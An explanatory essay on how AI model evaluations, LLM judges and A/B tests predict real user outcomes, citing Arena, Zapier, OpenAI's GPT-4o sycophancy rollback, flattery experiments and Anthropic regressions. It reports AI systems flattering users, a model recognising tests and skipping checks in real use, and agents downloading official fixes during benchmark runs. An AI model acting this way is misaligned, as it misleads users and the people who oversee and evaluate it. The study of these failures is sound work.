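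Length bias is a greater danger for the shop, because reply length is what it wants to change. A judge that tends to favor longer answers would mark down the new prompt's shorter replies even if customers found them clearer. An engineer can check for this by adding a few filler sentences to 50 good replies and seeing whether their grades rise.

Self-preference is an LLM judge's tendency to favor its own answers. Arena reported in September 2026 that LLM judges choose their own answers 70% more often than people choose those answers. For example, if people chose a model's answers in 40% of battles, that model would choose them in 68% as the judge.

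It is harder to say how much of this is favoritism. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that some of the measured bias comes from questions the judge can't answer. A model that gets a math problem wrong may also fail to recognize the right solution, and would pick a wrong one even if another model wrote it. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, found that strong models mostly prefer their own answers when those answers are better, but that the preference does harm when their answers are wrong.

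Whatever the cause, a team choosing between models shouldn't use one of the candidates as the judge. In the shop's comparison, both replies come from the same model, so self-preference should affect them about equally. Changing the judge can also shift a score by more than its quoted margin of error. Kargi and Salinas cite results from Arena-Hard, the fixed set of difficult prompts, where one judge gave Gemini 2.5 a win rate of 79.0%, plus or minus 2 points, and another gave it 49.1%, which moved the model from second place to eighth.

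#### Checking a judge against experts

Anthropic recommends checking the judge against human experts, using a separate judge for each quality, such as accuracy or tone, and letting the judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks information so that it doesn't invent a verdict. Once the judge works well, occasional human review is enough.

A judge's overall agreement with an expert can hide how often it misses bad replies. Suppose the shop's support manager labels 200 replies, 160 good and 40 bad. The judge passes 152 of the good ones and fails 28 of the bad ones, so it agrees with her 90% of the time. But it misses 30% of the bad replies, which are the ones the shop most needs to find. A judge that passed every reply would still agree with her 80% of the time, without catching any of the bad ones.

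The judge's mistakes also shrink the differences between versions. If *t* is the true share of good replies, then:

judge's pass rate = 0.95*t* + 0.30(1 − *t*)

The judge passes 82% of replies when 80% are good and 75.5% when 70% are good, so a ten-point fall in quality looks like a fall of 6.5 points. The team can recover the true rate by solving the equation for *t*, but with only 40 bad replies, the judge's real rate of catching them could be anywhere from about 56% to 84%.

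This correction works only if the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on both prompts. A judge biased toward long replies would fail more of the good short replies than of the good long ones. The manager should therefore label replies from both prompts, without knowing which prompt produced each reply.

### Better models that scored worse

Zapier, which makes software for automating office work, has an agent product that customers use to build their own automations. In a 2025 talk, *Turning Fails into Features*, Zapier engineers Wilinski and Balocco said that new models they considered "objectively stronger" did worse on the company's internal tests. They blamed tests that graded one step at a time. A typical test gave the agent a half-finished job and checked whether its next action was a particular tool call with particular settings.

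The engineers had built these tests from records of the model they already used, so the expected next step was usually the one that model would take. The scores therefore measured resemblance to the old model as well as quality. A new model that looked up a contact before opening the calendar could fail, even if it then booked the right meeting.

Zapier then began letting agents finish the whole job and grading the final result along with the tool calls and files produced on the way. Some tests now use an LLM judge with instructions a person wrote for that case, such as checking whether the agent retried after an unexpected calendar error. These tests can take up to an hour each. The engineers kept the single-step tests for fixing specific faults, where those tests still work well.

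Qodo, a startup whose software reviews code, had a similar problem with Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic says Qodo was unimpressed at first. Qodo's tests gave the model one attempt at a short coding task, but the model's gains were on longer, more complex work. Spotify cites this as a case where a controlled experiment would have shown the improvement. That is plausible, but Qodo instead wrote better automated tests, with longer tasks that an agent carries out in several steps.

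In both cases, the old score would have led the company to reject a better model. But neither account includes a measurement of how customers fared with the new models, so the evidence that they were better comes from the companies' engineers and other tests.

### Noise, harnesses and cost

A test also has to give repeatable results before it can predict anything else. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in each of three coding harnesses, then repeated many of the runs without changing anything. On 45 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified, switching to a different harness changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, the same share as rerunning the same harness.

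A test with 45 tasks would detect a 12-point difference between two harnesses only about half the time, while a test with 445 tasks would detect a difference of about 5 points four times out of five. A team that runs a few dozen tasks once and sees a 5-point gain has learned very little about its customers, because the gain may disappear if the team runs the tasks again.

Liu and Han did find some real differences between harnesses, but these depended on the model. The OpenCode harness scored 8 to 9 points below the other two when running Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set of tasks. This gap was associated with answers that hit a length limit, which OpenCode doesn't continue. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, OpenCode scored 14 points above one of those two, mini-SWE-agent.

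The test environment can also make a score useless as a prediction. In early runs with web access, the DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the official fix from GitHub in 71% of their attempts. A programmer with a new bug has no official fix to download, so those scores would have been of little use for predicting performance on real work. Liu and Han discarded them and ran everything offline.

A pass rate can be accurate and still omit what the company pays for the results. *HarnessTax* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), Arena's September study of coding harnesses, found up to a fivefold difference in cost for similar results. The study took 30 tasks from each of two benchmarks and ran each task three times. Thirty tasks are too few to rule out modest differences in success, but a fivefold difference in cost is easy to detect.

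This is only a weak argument against automated tests, since the researchers found the cost difference by running them. A team that reads only the pass rate would miss that difference. Anthropic suggests recording cost per task, response time and error rates on the same fixed set of tasks.

### From test scores to what users do

Votes are still opinions about answers, whereas the shop wants to know whether a higher score leads to fewer repeat contacts, and Spotify wants to know whether it leads to more subscribers staying. Spotify's engineers treat every automated score as a proxy that is valid only while it tracks the real outcome, and they expect it to drift. They recommend checking it against experiments, but their post gives no figures for how often their judges agree with their A/B tests. Wilinski and Balocco likewise call the A/B test the "ultimate verification method" without comparing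 its results with their test scores.

This comparison can easily mislead a team. Suppose the shop's judge passes 95% of replies about tracking a parcel and 60% of replies about disputed charges. Customers write again after 5% of the tracking conversations and 40% of the disputes. Across all conversations, customers will write again less often after replies that pass, so the judge will seem to predict real outcomes.

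But that pattern arises because tracking questions are easy. It would appear even if the judge couldn't distinguish a helpful short reply from a useless one. To learn whether the score predicts the effect of a change, the team has to compare versions randomly assigned to customers. Each experiment gives one comparison, so a shop that runs five a year would need four years to collect 20.

A moderately good score can still be useful for screening changes. About 12% of Spotify's A/B tests succeed, so suppose that 12 of every 100 proposed changes would help users, and that an automated test approves 80% of the helpful changes and 30% of the others. It would approve about 36 changes, of which roughly 10 would help. Running A/B tests on only those 36 would raise the success rate from 12% to 27% and avoid 64 experiments, but the company would lose two or three good ideas. If a team shipped on the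 score alone, nearly three quarters of the changes it shipped wouldn't help.

Spotify's engineers don't rule out that automated scores will one day predict outcomes well enough to replace some experiments. They think long tasks and long-term behavior will be the hardest to capture, because a test has to end well before a subscriber decides to cancel.

### When a model can recognize the test

A score can also fail to predict real use because the model behaves differently during the test. Tests often contain clues that real use lacks. A test customer may be called Jane Doe, have order number 12345 and explain the whole problem in one tidy paragraph, while real customers misspell words, send photos and forget their order numbers. A model's training data may include many tests, and the model can pick up on such clues.

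Automated scores can mislead most about faults that a model has learned to avoid when it recognizes a test. For example, an assistant might confirm a customer's identity when a message looks like a security test, but skip the check in an ordinary chat. The team would see a perfect score and have no reason to look further. Scores on simple factual tasks are less affected, since recognizing a test doesn't help a model find the right return deadline.

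Tests built from real conversations remove many of the clues that reveal a test. The shop could take last month's chats, replace names and addresses with realistic substitutes, and give the new version each chat up to the old assistant's reply. It could also check whether its older, invented tests look artificial by mixing them with an equal number of real chats and asking a model to tell which are invented. If the model is right much more than half the time, the assistant may be able to spot the invented tests too.

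Tool use is harder to reproduce in a test than messages are. Zapier records each tool's responses in the same form as in the live product, so engineers can turn a real failure into a test without sending a customer's email twice. But the recorded responses only cover the steps the old agent took, so to test whole jobs, Zapier builds artificial copies of its users' environments, where a new agent can take different steps.

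Recorded customer messages have the same limitation. If the old assistant asked for an order number and the new one asks for a photo, the customer's recorded answer no longer makes sense. The team can either grade only the first new reply, which misses faults that build up over a conversation, or have a language model play the customer from then on, which brings back some of the artificial clues.

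## Do users prefer the better answer?

A test that predicted users' votes and ratings perfectly would also reproduce their mistakes. Suppose a customer asks a shop's AI assistant whether she can return a coat she bought 40 days ago, when the limit is 30 days. One version warmly tells her to send it back, and another politely tells her she is too late. She would probably give the warm reply a thumbs-up, although it is wrong.

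People can tell right away whether a reply is clear, friendly and relevant. They find it harder to judge whether it is true, since they usually asked because they didn't know the answer, and they can't yet tell whether they will regret following it. Both Arena's voters and users who rate replies in an A/B test have this problem. An A/B test can avoid it by measuring a later outcome, such as refused returns, but only if the team has thought to measure it.

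### Separating style from content

In the summer of 2024, GPT-4o-mini, a small model, ranked surprisingly high on Arena, and the Claude models ranked lower than many people expected from using them. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang found that presentation partly explained these rankings. Their method, style control, adds measures of an answer's appearance to the Bradley–Terry model that turns votes into scores. They used length in tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists.

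Each measure compares the two answers in a battle. For length, it is:

*z* = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Dividing by the total makes the difference proportional. An answer of 520 tokens against one of 500 gives a *z* of 0.02, while 40 against 20 gives 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens both times. With length as the only style measure, the chance that A wins becomes:

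P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β_A − β_B + γ*z*)))

Here β_A and β_B are the strengths of the two models, and γ measures how much length influences voters. The software estimates all three together from the votes. Suppose γ is 0.5 and two equally strong models differ only in length, with A writing 400 tokens and B writing 200. A would win 54% of battles, which is worth about 29 points on the leaderboard. The ordinary calculation would include those points in A's score, while style control attributes them to length.

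When the researchers corrected for all four measures, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place. Length had by far the largest effect. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues later added emojis and emotional tone to the measures. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival ranking that also corrects for how long an answer takes to load.

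The correction can remove too much. Showing the working makes a math answer longer and often better. Since nobody assigned the lengths at random, the calculation can't fully separate voters who like long answers from voters who like good answers that happen to be long. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and planned randomized trials to find out which preference explains the votes. The shop could run a small trial by having its staff write a long and a short version of each of 50 replies, with the same facts in both.

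Arena also argues that good formatting and prose are real merits in a chat, because an answer has to communicate. A customer finds a return deadline faster in a short list than in the middle of a dense paragraph, and a ranking that ignored this would be less useful to the shop. Arena worries more that polish can hide errors. Style control doesn't address that directly, because it doesn't measure whether an answer is true. It would raise the score of a model that wrote short, plain answers whether or not they were true.

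### Arena's check of the facts

In July 2026 Arena introduced a ranking that includes a direct check of accuracy. Its software picks battles at random and breaks each answer into single claims. It keeps claims that can be checked on the web, such as the age of the US president, and drops opinions, such as whether the president is doing a good job. A system of search agents then looks up each claim and estimates the probability that it is true. Arena adjusts these estimates using a set of claims it has already checked, so that about 80% of the claims rated at 80% should be true.

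The answer with the higher average probability wins the factual comparison, and a wider gap counts as a stronger win. Arena scales these results so that they vary about as much as people's votes do. It needs extra rules for answers that make no checkable claims:

| Answers with checkable claims | Result of the factual comparison |
|---|---|
| Both | The answer with the higher average wins |
| One, and its claims are true on the whole | A tie |
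| One, and its claims are false on the whole | The answer with the false claims loses |
| Neither | No factual result, though the vote still counts |

Arena checked more than two million claims. About 1.3 million came from roughly 130,000 battles in its general text arena, and the rest came from about 40,000 battles in an arena for models with web search. At least one answer made a checkable claim in 76% of the text battles. The average text answer made five checkable claims, and 87% of all the claims were true. If errors fell at random, an answer with five claims would be entirely correct about half the time. Errors probably cluster in difficult subjects, so the share of fully correct answers is likely higher, but a voter who read only for tone and usefulness would still miss many mistakes.

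Arena found only a weak positive correlation across models between factual accuracy and popularity with voters. Most models at the top of the ordinary ranking lost points as Arena gave accuracy more weight. OpenAI's GPT models and the Grok models tended to rise or hold steady, while Claude and Gemini models tended to fall or hold steady. Meta's muse-spark-1.1 and Baidu's ernie-5.1 fell sharply.

Voters can prefer a less accurate answer without liking its errors, because many votes depend on things a fact-checker ignores, such as whether a poem is good or whether the answer addressed the question. Arena gives two reasons why accuracy and popularity diverge. A model that declines to answer makes no mistakes but annoys the person who asked. A long answer full of facts looks thorough and wins votes, but each additional fact is another chance to be wrong. A team therefore has to measure accuracy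 separately rather than infer it from votes.

The combined ranking weights factual results at 25% and people's votes at 75%. Arena considers this enough to keep an inaccurate model away from the top without promoting one that is accurate but useless. Visitors see the combined ranking only if they switch it on.

The checker is automated, so it can make mistakes that no person reviews. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) calls it "very pedantic". The checker also can't verify claims about the conversation itself, such as an agent's claim to have run some tests.

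The rules also favor answers that make few or no checkable claims. A model that never made one could not lose a factual comparison, since it would tie with truthful opponents and beat those that made false claims. An answer with nine true claims and one false one gets a lower average than an answer with a single true claim. Arena accepts this because it relies on the votes to penalize unhelpful answers, which is another reason to keep the factual weight well below 100%.

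### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Factual errors can be checked, but flattery is harder to catch because a reply can encourage someone to do something foolish without saying anything false. The best-documented case is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew, where the problem began in training.

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to a prompt, the training software rates them using a mixture of reward signals, and the model becomes more likely to write responses like the highly rated ones. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. This was reasonable because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users also tend to favor responses that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the new signal, together with other changes that had each looked good alone,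 weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, reconstructed what happened next from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers produced many versions of the update and ran A/B tests on the few that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. Users preferred the responses from one version, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back the next day after using it.

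HH still had to go through what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to a new model for hours and judge whether it behaves as it should. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH seemed off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had opened a discussion channel specifically about sycophancy, but OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

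The company released HH anyway, starting on Thursday, April 24, and finishing the next day. Users complained almost immediately. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

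#### A missing test, the wrong measures and an overruled warning

OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, but none of the tests that decided a release measured sycophancy. Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. A common test is to ask a model for feedback on a poem or an argument, ask again after adding that the user really likes it, and have a judge compare the two replies. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, ran this test on GPT-5.4-mini without special instructions. In 94.7% of the cases where the judge saw a difference, the feedback was more positive when the user had said they liked the work.

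Their results also show that ordinary tests can fail to detect when a model has started flattering users. They gave GPT-5.4-mini different system prompts, including one that told it to put accuracy first and another that told it to agree with the user even if that made its answers less accurate. On a standard exam in which no user expressed an opinion, both versions scored about 53%. When a simulated user repeatedly argued for wrong answers on a different set of questions, the version told to be accurate finished with 81.9% correct and the most agreeable version with 8.7%.

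The A/B test failed for another reason. It recorded thumbs ratings, choices between pairs of answers and how much people used the product, all of which can favor a model because it flatters users. Adding more users would have made the results more precise without removing this bias. The thumbs ratings were also a poor independent check because OpenAI had just trained the model to earn good ones.

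Finally, OpenAI's managers released the update because the numbers were good, despite a warning from their testers. Willison considered this the biggest mistake. It is easier to see in hindsight, and OpenAI has not published how often its testers have felt uneasy about an update that turned out to be fine. If they object to every second release, their unease is of little use to managers. But here the numbers and the testers were measuring different things, so good A/B test results were no reason to dismiss the objection. OpenAI has since given testers' judgments more weight in its release rules.

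### What experiments have found about flattery

Researchers have since run controlled experiments on how people usually respond to a flattering assistant, which one incident can't show. The results depend a great deal on what the researchers compare flattery with.

In the most realistic experiment in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 800 people each discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each person a chatbot that either took their side or told them they had been wrong. People whose chatbot took their side became more convinced that they were right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were about 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship.

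Participants in this experiment and two others, which used invented quarrels and about 1,600 more people, also rated the flattering replies 9–15% higher in quality and were about 13% more inclined to return for similar advice. If the shop had used those ratings to choose between the chatbots, it would have chosen the one that left people less willing to make peace.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments had no neutral chatbot, because participants often took neutral replies as approval. The ratings may therefore reflect a dislike of criticism as much as a liking for flattery. The researchers also measured what participants intended to do about the quarrel, but didn't check whether they later apologized.

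Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, included a neutral chatbot that presented several views without taking sides. The model kept drifting towards agreement, so they had to add a second step to remove approving language from its replies. In one experiment, 500 people spoke briefly with unlabelled flattering, neutral and challenging chatbots, then chose which they would most like to continue with. The flattering one got 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third or so expected by chance.

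People who chose this assistant were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. A team that asked only which assistant users preferred would miss that distinction. If the team then released a single version to everybody, it also wouldn't learn that 45.4% of people had wanted something else.

The same researchers followed 1,364 people for three weeks, and those who had a chatbot held 12 conversations each. Users of the flattering chatbot found the conversations more helpful and felt better afterward than users of the neutral one. But they reported slightly less satisfaction with their real social lives, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale against 5.70. This is a small difference on a secondary measure, and they spent no less time with other people. Still, a short A/B test based on how people rate each conversation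 would miss this kind of effect or even count it as an improvement.

#### More flattery than usual

A product team usually wants to know whether a change has made its already fairly agreeable assistant worse, and rarely has to choose between a flattering assistant and a stern one. Two experiments suggest that users don't reward additional flattery.

Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss topics such as a four-day working week with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. People rated their satisfaction with the version told to put accuracy first at an average of 3.76 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary model, and found it less respectful and less trustworthy. The versions told to flatter did no better than the ordinary one. In a separate task, 198 people used the four versions for feedback on emails they had written, and the final emails were about equally good whichever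 version had helped.

The researchers measured accuracy on test questions and satisfaction in conversations about matters of opinion, so no participant chose between a true answer and a false one. The results therefore don't show that people knowingly prefer false answers. The accurate version may also have been blunter. If so, a team could raise its ratings by changing how it disagrees, without making it agree more often.

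*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against the fear that ordinary chatbots reinforce people's existing opinions. About 1,500 people each made ten decisions from a set of 30, including how to invest money and how much to give to a stranger. They said which way they were leaning and were then randomly assigned to an ordinary chatbot, a more flattering one or no chatbot.

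The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Even so, users who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had no chatbot. They also became slightly more accurate in tasks with a correct answer. The researchers think people learned something from the chatbot's arguments and made some allowance for its bias.

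With the more flattering chatbot, nearly all of this narrowing disappeared. Participants also rated it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable than the ordinary one. These differences are tiny, but they go in the opposite direction from the HH result. Users may like a certain amount of agreement and tire of more. If so, an A/B test could catch a change that went well past that amount, as long as the extra flattery was obvious enough to annoy people during the test.

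These results don't invalidate those of Cheng and colleagues. A biased adviser can still give an investor a useful fact, but it mostly tells someone who has quarreled with a friend that the friend is at fault. Chatbots can also mislead people in tasks with a right answer. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), participants tried to discover a hidden rule with help from a popular chatbot. The chatbot's default replies made them more confident without bringing them any closer to the rule.

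### Whether users notice

If the flattery is strong, a team may be able to fix its A/B test by asking users directly whether the assistant flatters them. In an experiment for *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.32 standard deviations more sycophantic than mild ones. If the ratings follow bell curves, a random person's rating of a highly sycophantic chatbot would be higher than another's rating of a mild one about 95% of the time. "Did the assistant agree with you too readily?" is therefore a better survey question than "Were you satisfied?"

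But people don't always recognize flattery without such a question. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often described the flattering chatbot as "objective" or "fair". Recognizing flattery doesn't necessarily protect people either. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found that warnings changed people's opinion of the chatbot but did not reduce its effect on them.

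Ratings from real users show a similar pattern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify more than 500,000 conversations that Claude users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs or values, or lead the user to hand over personal decisions. One example is a chatbot confirming that someone's neighbors are plotting against him. These conversations had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

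Some conversations showed signs that the harm had actually happened. Among these, ratings were well below average when users had acted on the chatbot's words or adopted its moral judgments, and many of those users expressed regret, for instance about sending a message that didn't sound like them. But ratings stayed above average when users had come to believe something false. A team can therefore use thumbs-down ratings to find only the harm that users have noticed.

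The study can't show that the harmful content caused the high ratings. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful reply. But the study does show that a team can't treat a good average rating as evidence that its users are unharmed.

### The case for trusting users anyway

Teams that overrule their users' preferences take a risk too. An adult who has had a bad day may want sympathy and know that it isn't advice. A company that withholds sympathy because a study found critical replies healthier is deciding how its customers should live. OpenAI conceded in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that no single default could suit all of the 500 million people then using ChatGPT each week, and promised users more control over the chatbot's personality.

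The objection became a practical problem in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, a less flattering model. Al-Sibai reported in *OpenAI Seems Really Confused About Why People Use ChatGPT* that many devoted users were furious. Some told the company that the new model was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend. By the end of November, customers could choose between personalities such as "candid" and "friendly".

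Offering a choice of personalities respects people's tastes, but it doesn't settle every case. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, most people chose the flattering chatbot after trying the alternatives, so a menu would still expose them to any harm that chatbot does. The shop can separate taste from correctness more easily. Its customers may prefer a chatty reply or a brief one, but none of them wants the wrong return deadline, even in a reply they enjoy reading. The shop can use ratings to guide the tone and check the deadline against its own policy.

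Experts can also be wrong. OpenAI describes its testers' work as partly a matter of "judgment and taste", and a handful of employees can't share the tastes of hundreds of millions of people. The team that objected to HH had spent years making ChatGPT warmer. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the effect of an ordinary sycophantic chatbot, and 82.3% expected it to push people further apart, but it brought them closer together. Their error doesn't show that hands-on testers are unreliable, since the researchers were forecasting an experiment rather than trying out a product, but it is a reason to test experts' worries.

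The same experiment gives some support to the view that competition will limit flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann sent their standard opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. Every model favored the user's leaning, but the tendency had not grown significantly since 2024. Companies could sell models that flatter more, but their users don't seem to be asking for them.

Real users exposed HH within days, after the tests and the A/B experiment had missed it, which is a strong argument for watching a release closely and being able to reverse it. But the users who complained first were the most vocal ones, and the flattery they noticed was absurd. OpenAI went back to a version called GG, released in late March, which chief executive Sam Altman also considered too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company kept GG because it didn't want to lose that version's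 gains in math, science and coding. Users had been using GG for about a month without complaining on a similar scale, although in March some had begun sending Altman strange emails saying the chatbot understood them as no person ever had.

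## Why tests and small trials miss regressions that users notice

The flattery in the GPT-4o update was so extreme that many people noticed it at once. Most regressions are smaller or affect fewer people. In the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026, Anthropic's own checks missed a decline in Claude's quality, and users complained for weeks before the company traced their complaints to real faults.

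### Three server faults in August and September 2025

The routing error began on August 5 and at first affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. On August 29, engineers made a routine change to how they spread work across servers, which accidentally sent many more short requests to the servers meant for long texts. The share of affected requests peaked at 16% two days later.

These percentages understate how many people were affected by the fault. Anthropic found that about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Even at a rate of 0.8%, someone who sends 45 separate requests has a 30% chance of at least one going to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages also tended to go to the same server as the first, so one user could get many poor answers in a row while a colleague got none.

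The other two faults came from code that Anthropic released on August 25 and 26. One was the wrong setting that put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers and also caused obvious syntax errors in code. The other came from an attempt to fix an earlier bug. A model writes by choosing each word fragment from a list of probable ones, and in December 2024 engineers found that some servers occasionally dropped the most probable fragment, so they added a workaround. In August they rewrote the code to remove what they thought was the cause, and took the workaround out.

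The workaround had been hiding a deeper bug in the step that finds the most probable fragments. That step sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only with certain models and when certain numbers of requests were processed together. Turning on debugging tools could change the outcome, and the same prompt could fail once and work the next time.

Anthropic normally checks such changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measures, spot checks by engineers and a canary release. The benchmarks missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. If a coding agent makes a syntax error, it can read the error message and fix the mistake. The benchmark then records a success, although a user would have waited longer and perhaps trusted the agent less.

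A canary release could easily miss the routing error too. Suppose requests normally succeed 80% of the time, but only 40% of the time on the wrong servers. In a canary of 5,000 requests, about 40 would go to the wrong servers, and 16 more requests than usual would fail. But about 1,000 would fail anyway, and chance typically moves that number up or down by 28.

Users' reports exposed the faults. Anthropic began investigating in late August, when complaints became more frequent and persistent. It removed the wrong setting on September 2 and began fixing the routing on September 4. On September 12 it withdrew the faulty selection code from another model, Opus 3, after noticing reports that matched the bug.

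### Three changes to Claude Code in March and April 2026

The first of the 2026 changes deliberately reduced how long Claude Code reasons by default. Anthropic had tested the lower setting and found slightly less intelligent results and much shorter waits on most tasks. It judged that users would accept the trade and explained the change in a dialog box. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Engineers made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on the new default. Anthropic reversed the change on April 7, after users said they would rather have better answers by default and choose less reasoning for simple tasks.

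Keeping a default is weak evidence of liking it. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team wrote on the forum Hacker News, as bcherny, that the dialog let people opt out of the change. One user replied that they hadn't known about it until the quality "nosedived", and that they had lost perhaps a day of work.

The second change did contain a bug. Once a session had sat idle for an hour, Claude Code kept clearing its old reasoning, so it had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests, and employees' own use of the product. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce, and one hid the bug in most sessions that engineers ran from the command line. The engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and released a fix on April 10.

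Resuming old sessions is normal for some users, though Anthropic called it a corner case. Willison had 11 sessions open when he read the company's account, and estimated that he spent more time prompting in old sessions than in new ones. A test that starts a fresh session for every task would never trigger this bug.

Ordinary software tests can also pass while an agent gets worse, because they check whether its functions run, not how well it does its job. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) examined releases of Qwen Code, an open-source coding agent. One release increased the number of tokens the agent used by 139% and another by 182%, and both passed every automated check. The project had no automated test of how many tasks the agent solved or how many tokens it used.

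The third change, the word limit, closely resembles the shop's plan for shorter replies. It capped the length of final replies and limited text between tool calls to 25 words. After weeks of clean test results, Anthropic released it together with a new model, Opus 4.7, which made it harder for users to tell whether the prompt or the model caused what they saw. Engineers discovered the harm only because they were already investigating complaints. The 3% drop in their broader tests appeared with both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

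### How small a drop a test can detect

Suppose the 3% drop means that an agent's success rate falls from 80% to 77%. If a team runs the old version on 500 tasks and the new one on a different 500, it has a 21% chance of getting a statistically significant result. To raise that chance to 80%, the team would need about 2,900 tasks for each version, by the same rule that gives the size of an A/B test.

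Running both versions on the same tasks makes the comparison more sensitive, because neither version can get an easier set. The team then looks at the difference on each task instead of comparing two totals. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of tasks such a comparison needs. For 80% power at the 5% level, with *K* runs of each task by each version, it is:

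n = 7.84 × (ω² + σ_A²/*K* + σ_B²/*K*) / δ²

Here δ is the drop the team wants to detect, and ω² measures how much the true gap between the versions varies from task to task. The two σ² terms measure how much each version's result varies when it repeats the same task. Repeating each task more times shrinks the σ² terms but leaves ω² unchanged.

To use the formula, a team has to estimate these terms from earlier tests. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that, with one run per task, the three terms usually add up to about *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the success rate. For an agent that succeeds 80% of the time, this is 0.16. If ω² accounts for a fifth of that, roughly the upper end of what Wang found on a set of 500 math problems, the results are:

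| Comparison | Chance that 500 tasks reveal the drop | Tasks needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Different tasks for each version, one run each | 21% | about 2,900 per version |
| Same tasks, one run each | 39% | about 1,400 |
| Same tasks, five runs each | 80% | about 500 |

Running 500 tasks five times takes more computing than running 1,400 tasks once, but repeating a task is usually easier than writing a good new one. Wang demonstrated the gain with two versions of a model on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. An unpaired comparison showed no meaningful difference. Comparing the versions task by task put the difference at 1.7 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96 for statistical significance. Averaging over five successive checkpoints (saved stages of training) raised it to 3.5.

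A test is weaker when its tasks are related, because a model tends to pass or fail them together. Miller found that the true margin of error on one reading test, which asks several questions about each passage, was three times what a simple calculation gave. The shop likewise learns less from ten messages about the same refund dispute than from ten about different problems.

Many teams run each task only once. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, analyzed 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that a single-run score could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run was picked. Scores also depend on the test machine. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* found a 6-point gap on Terminal-Bench 2.0 between the setups with the most and the least computing resources. A team that tests the old version on Monday and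 the new one on Friday, on a busier machine, could miss a real 3-point loss or record a false one.

Published margins of error may also be too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40–60% too small. If the reported standard error is half the true one, a harmless change will look significant about a third of the time instead of 5%. Engineers who see that many false alarms may start to ignore real regressions.

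### A large fault in a few requests

The word limit probably caused a small loss in many sessions. The routing error was harder to detect in an average because it affected few requests at first. If it cut success from 80% to 40% in 0.8% of requests, the overall rate would fall by 0.32 points. An A/B test would need roughly 250,000 requests per group to detect this, and more if requests from the same conversation tend to fail together. At the error's peak of 16% of requests, the overall rate would fall by 6.4 points, and about 680 requests per group would be enough.

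Running an evaluation on the live servers would not solve this by itself. Of 500 test tasks, about four would go to the wrong servers, and one or two of those would fail because of it.

If the team instead splits the results by type of server, it compares 80% directly with 40% and needs only about 20 requests of each kind. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, it would collect 20 of them from the first 2,500. This assumes the team can tell which requests succeeded, but in live use it may have to rely on signs such as a user interrupting the agent or repeating a question.

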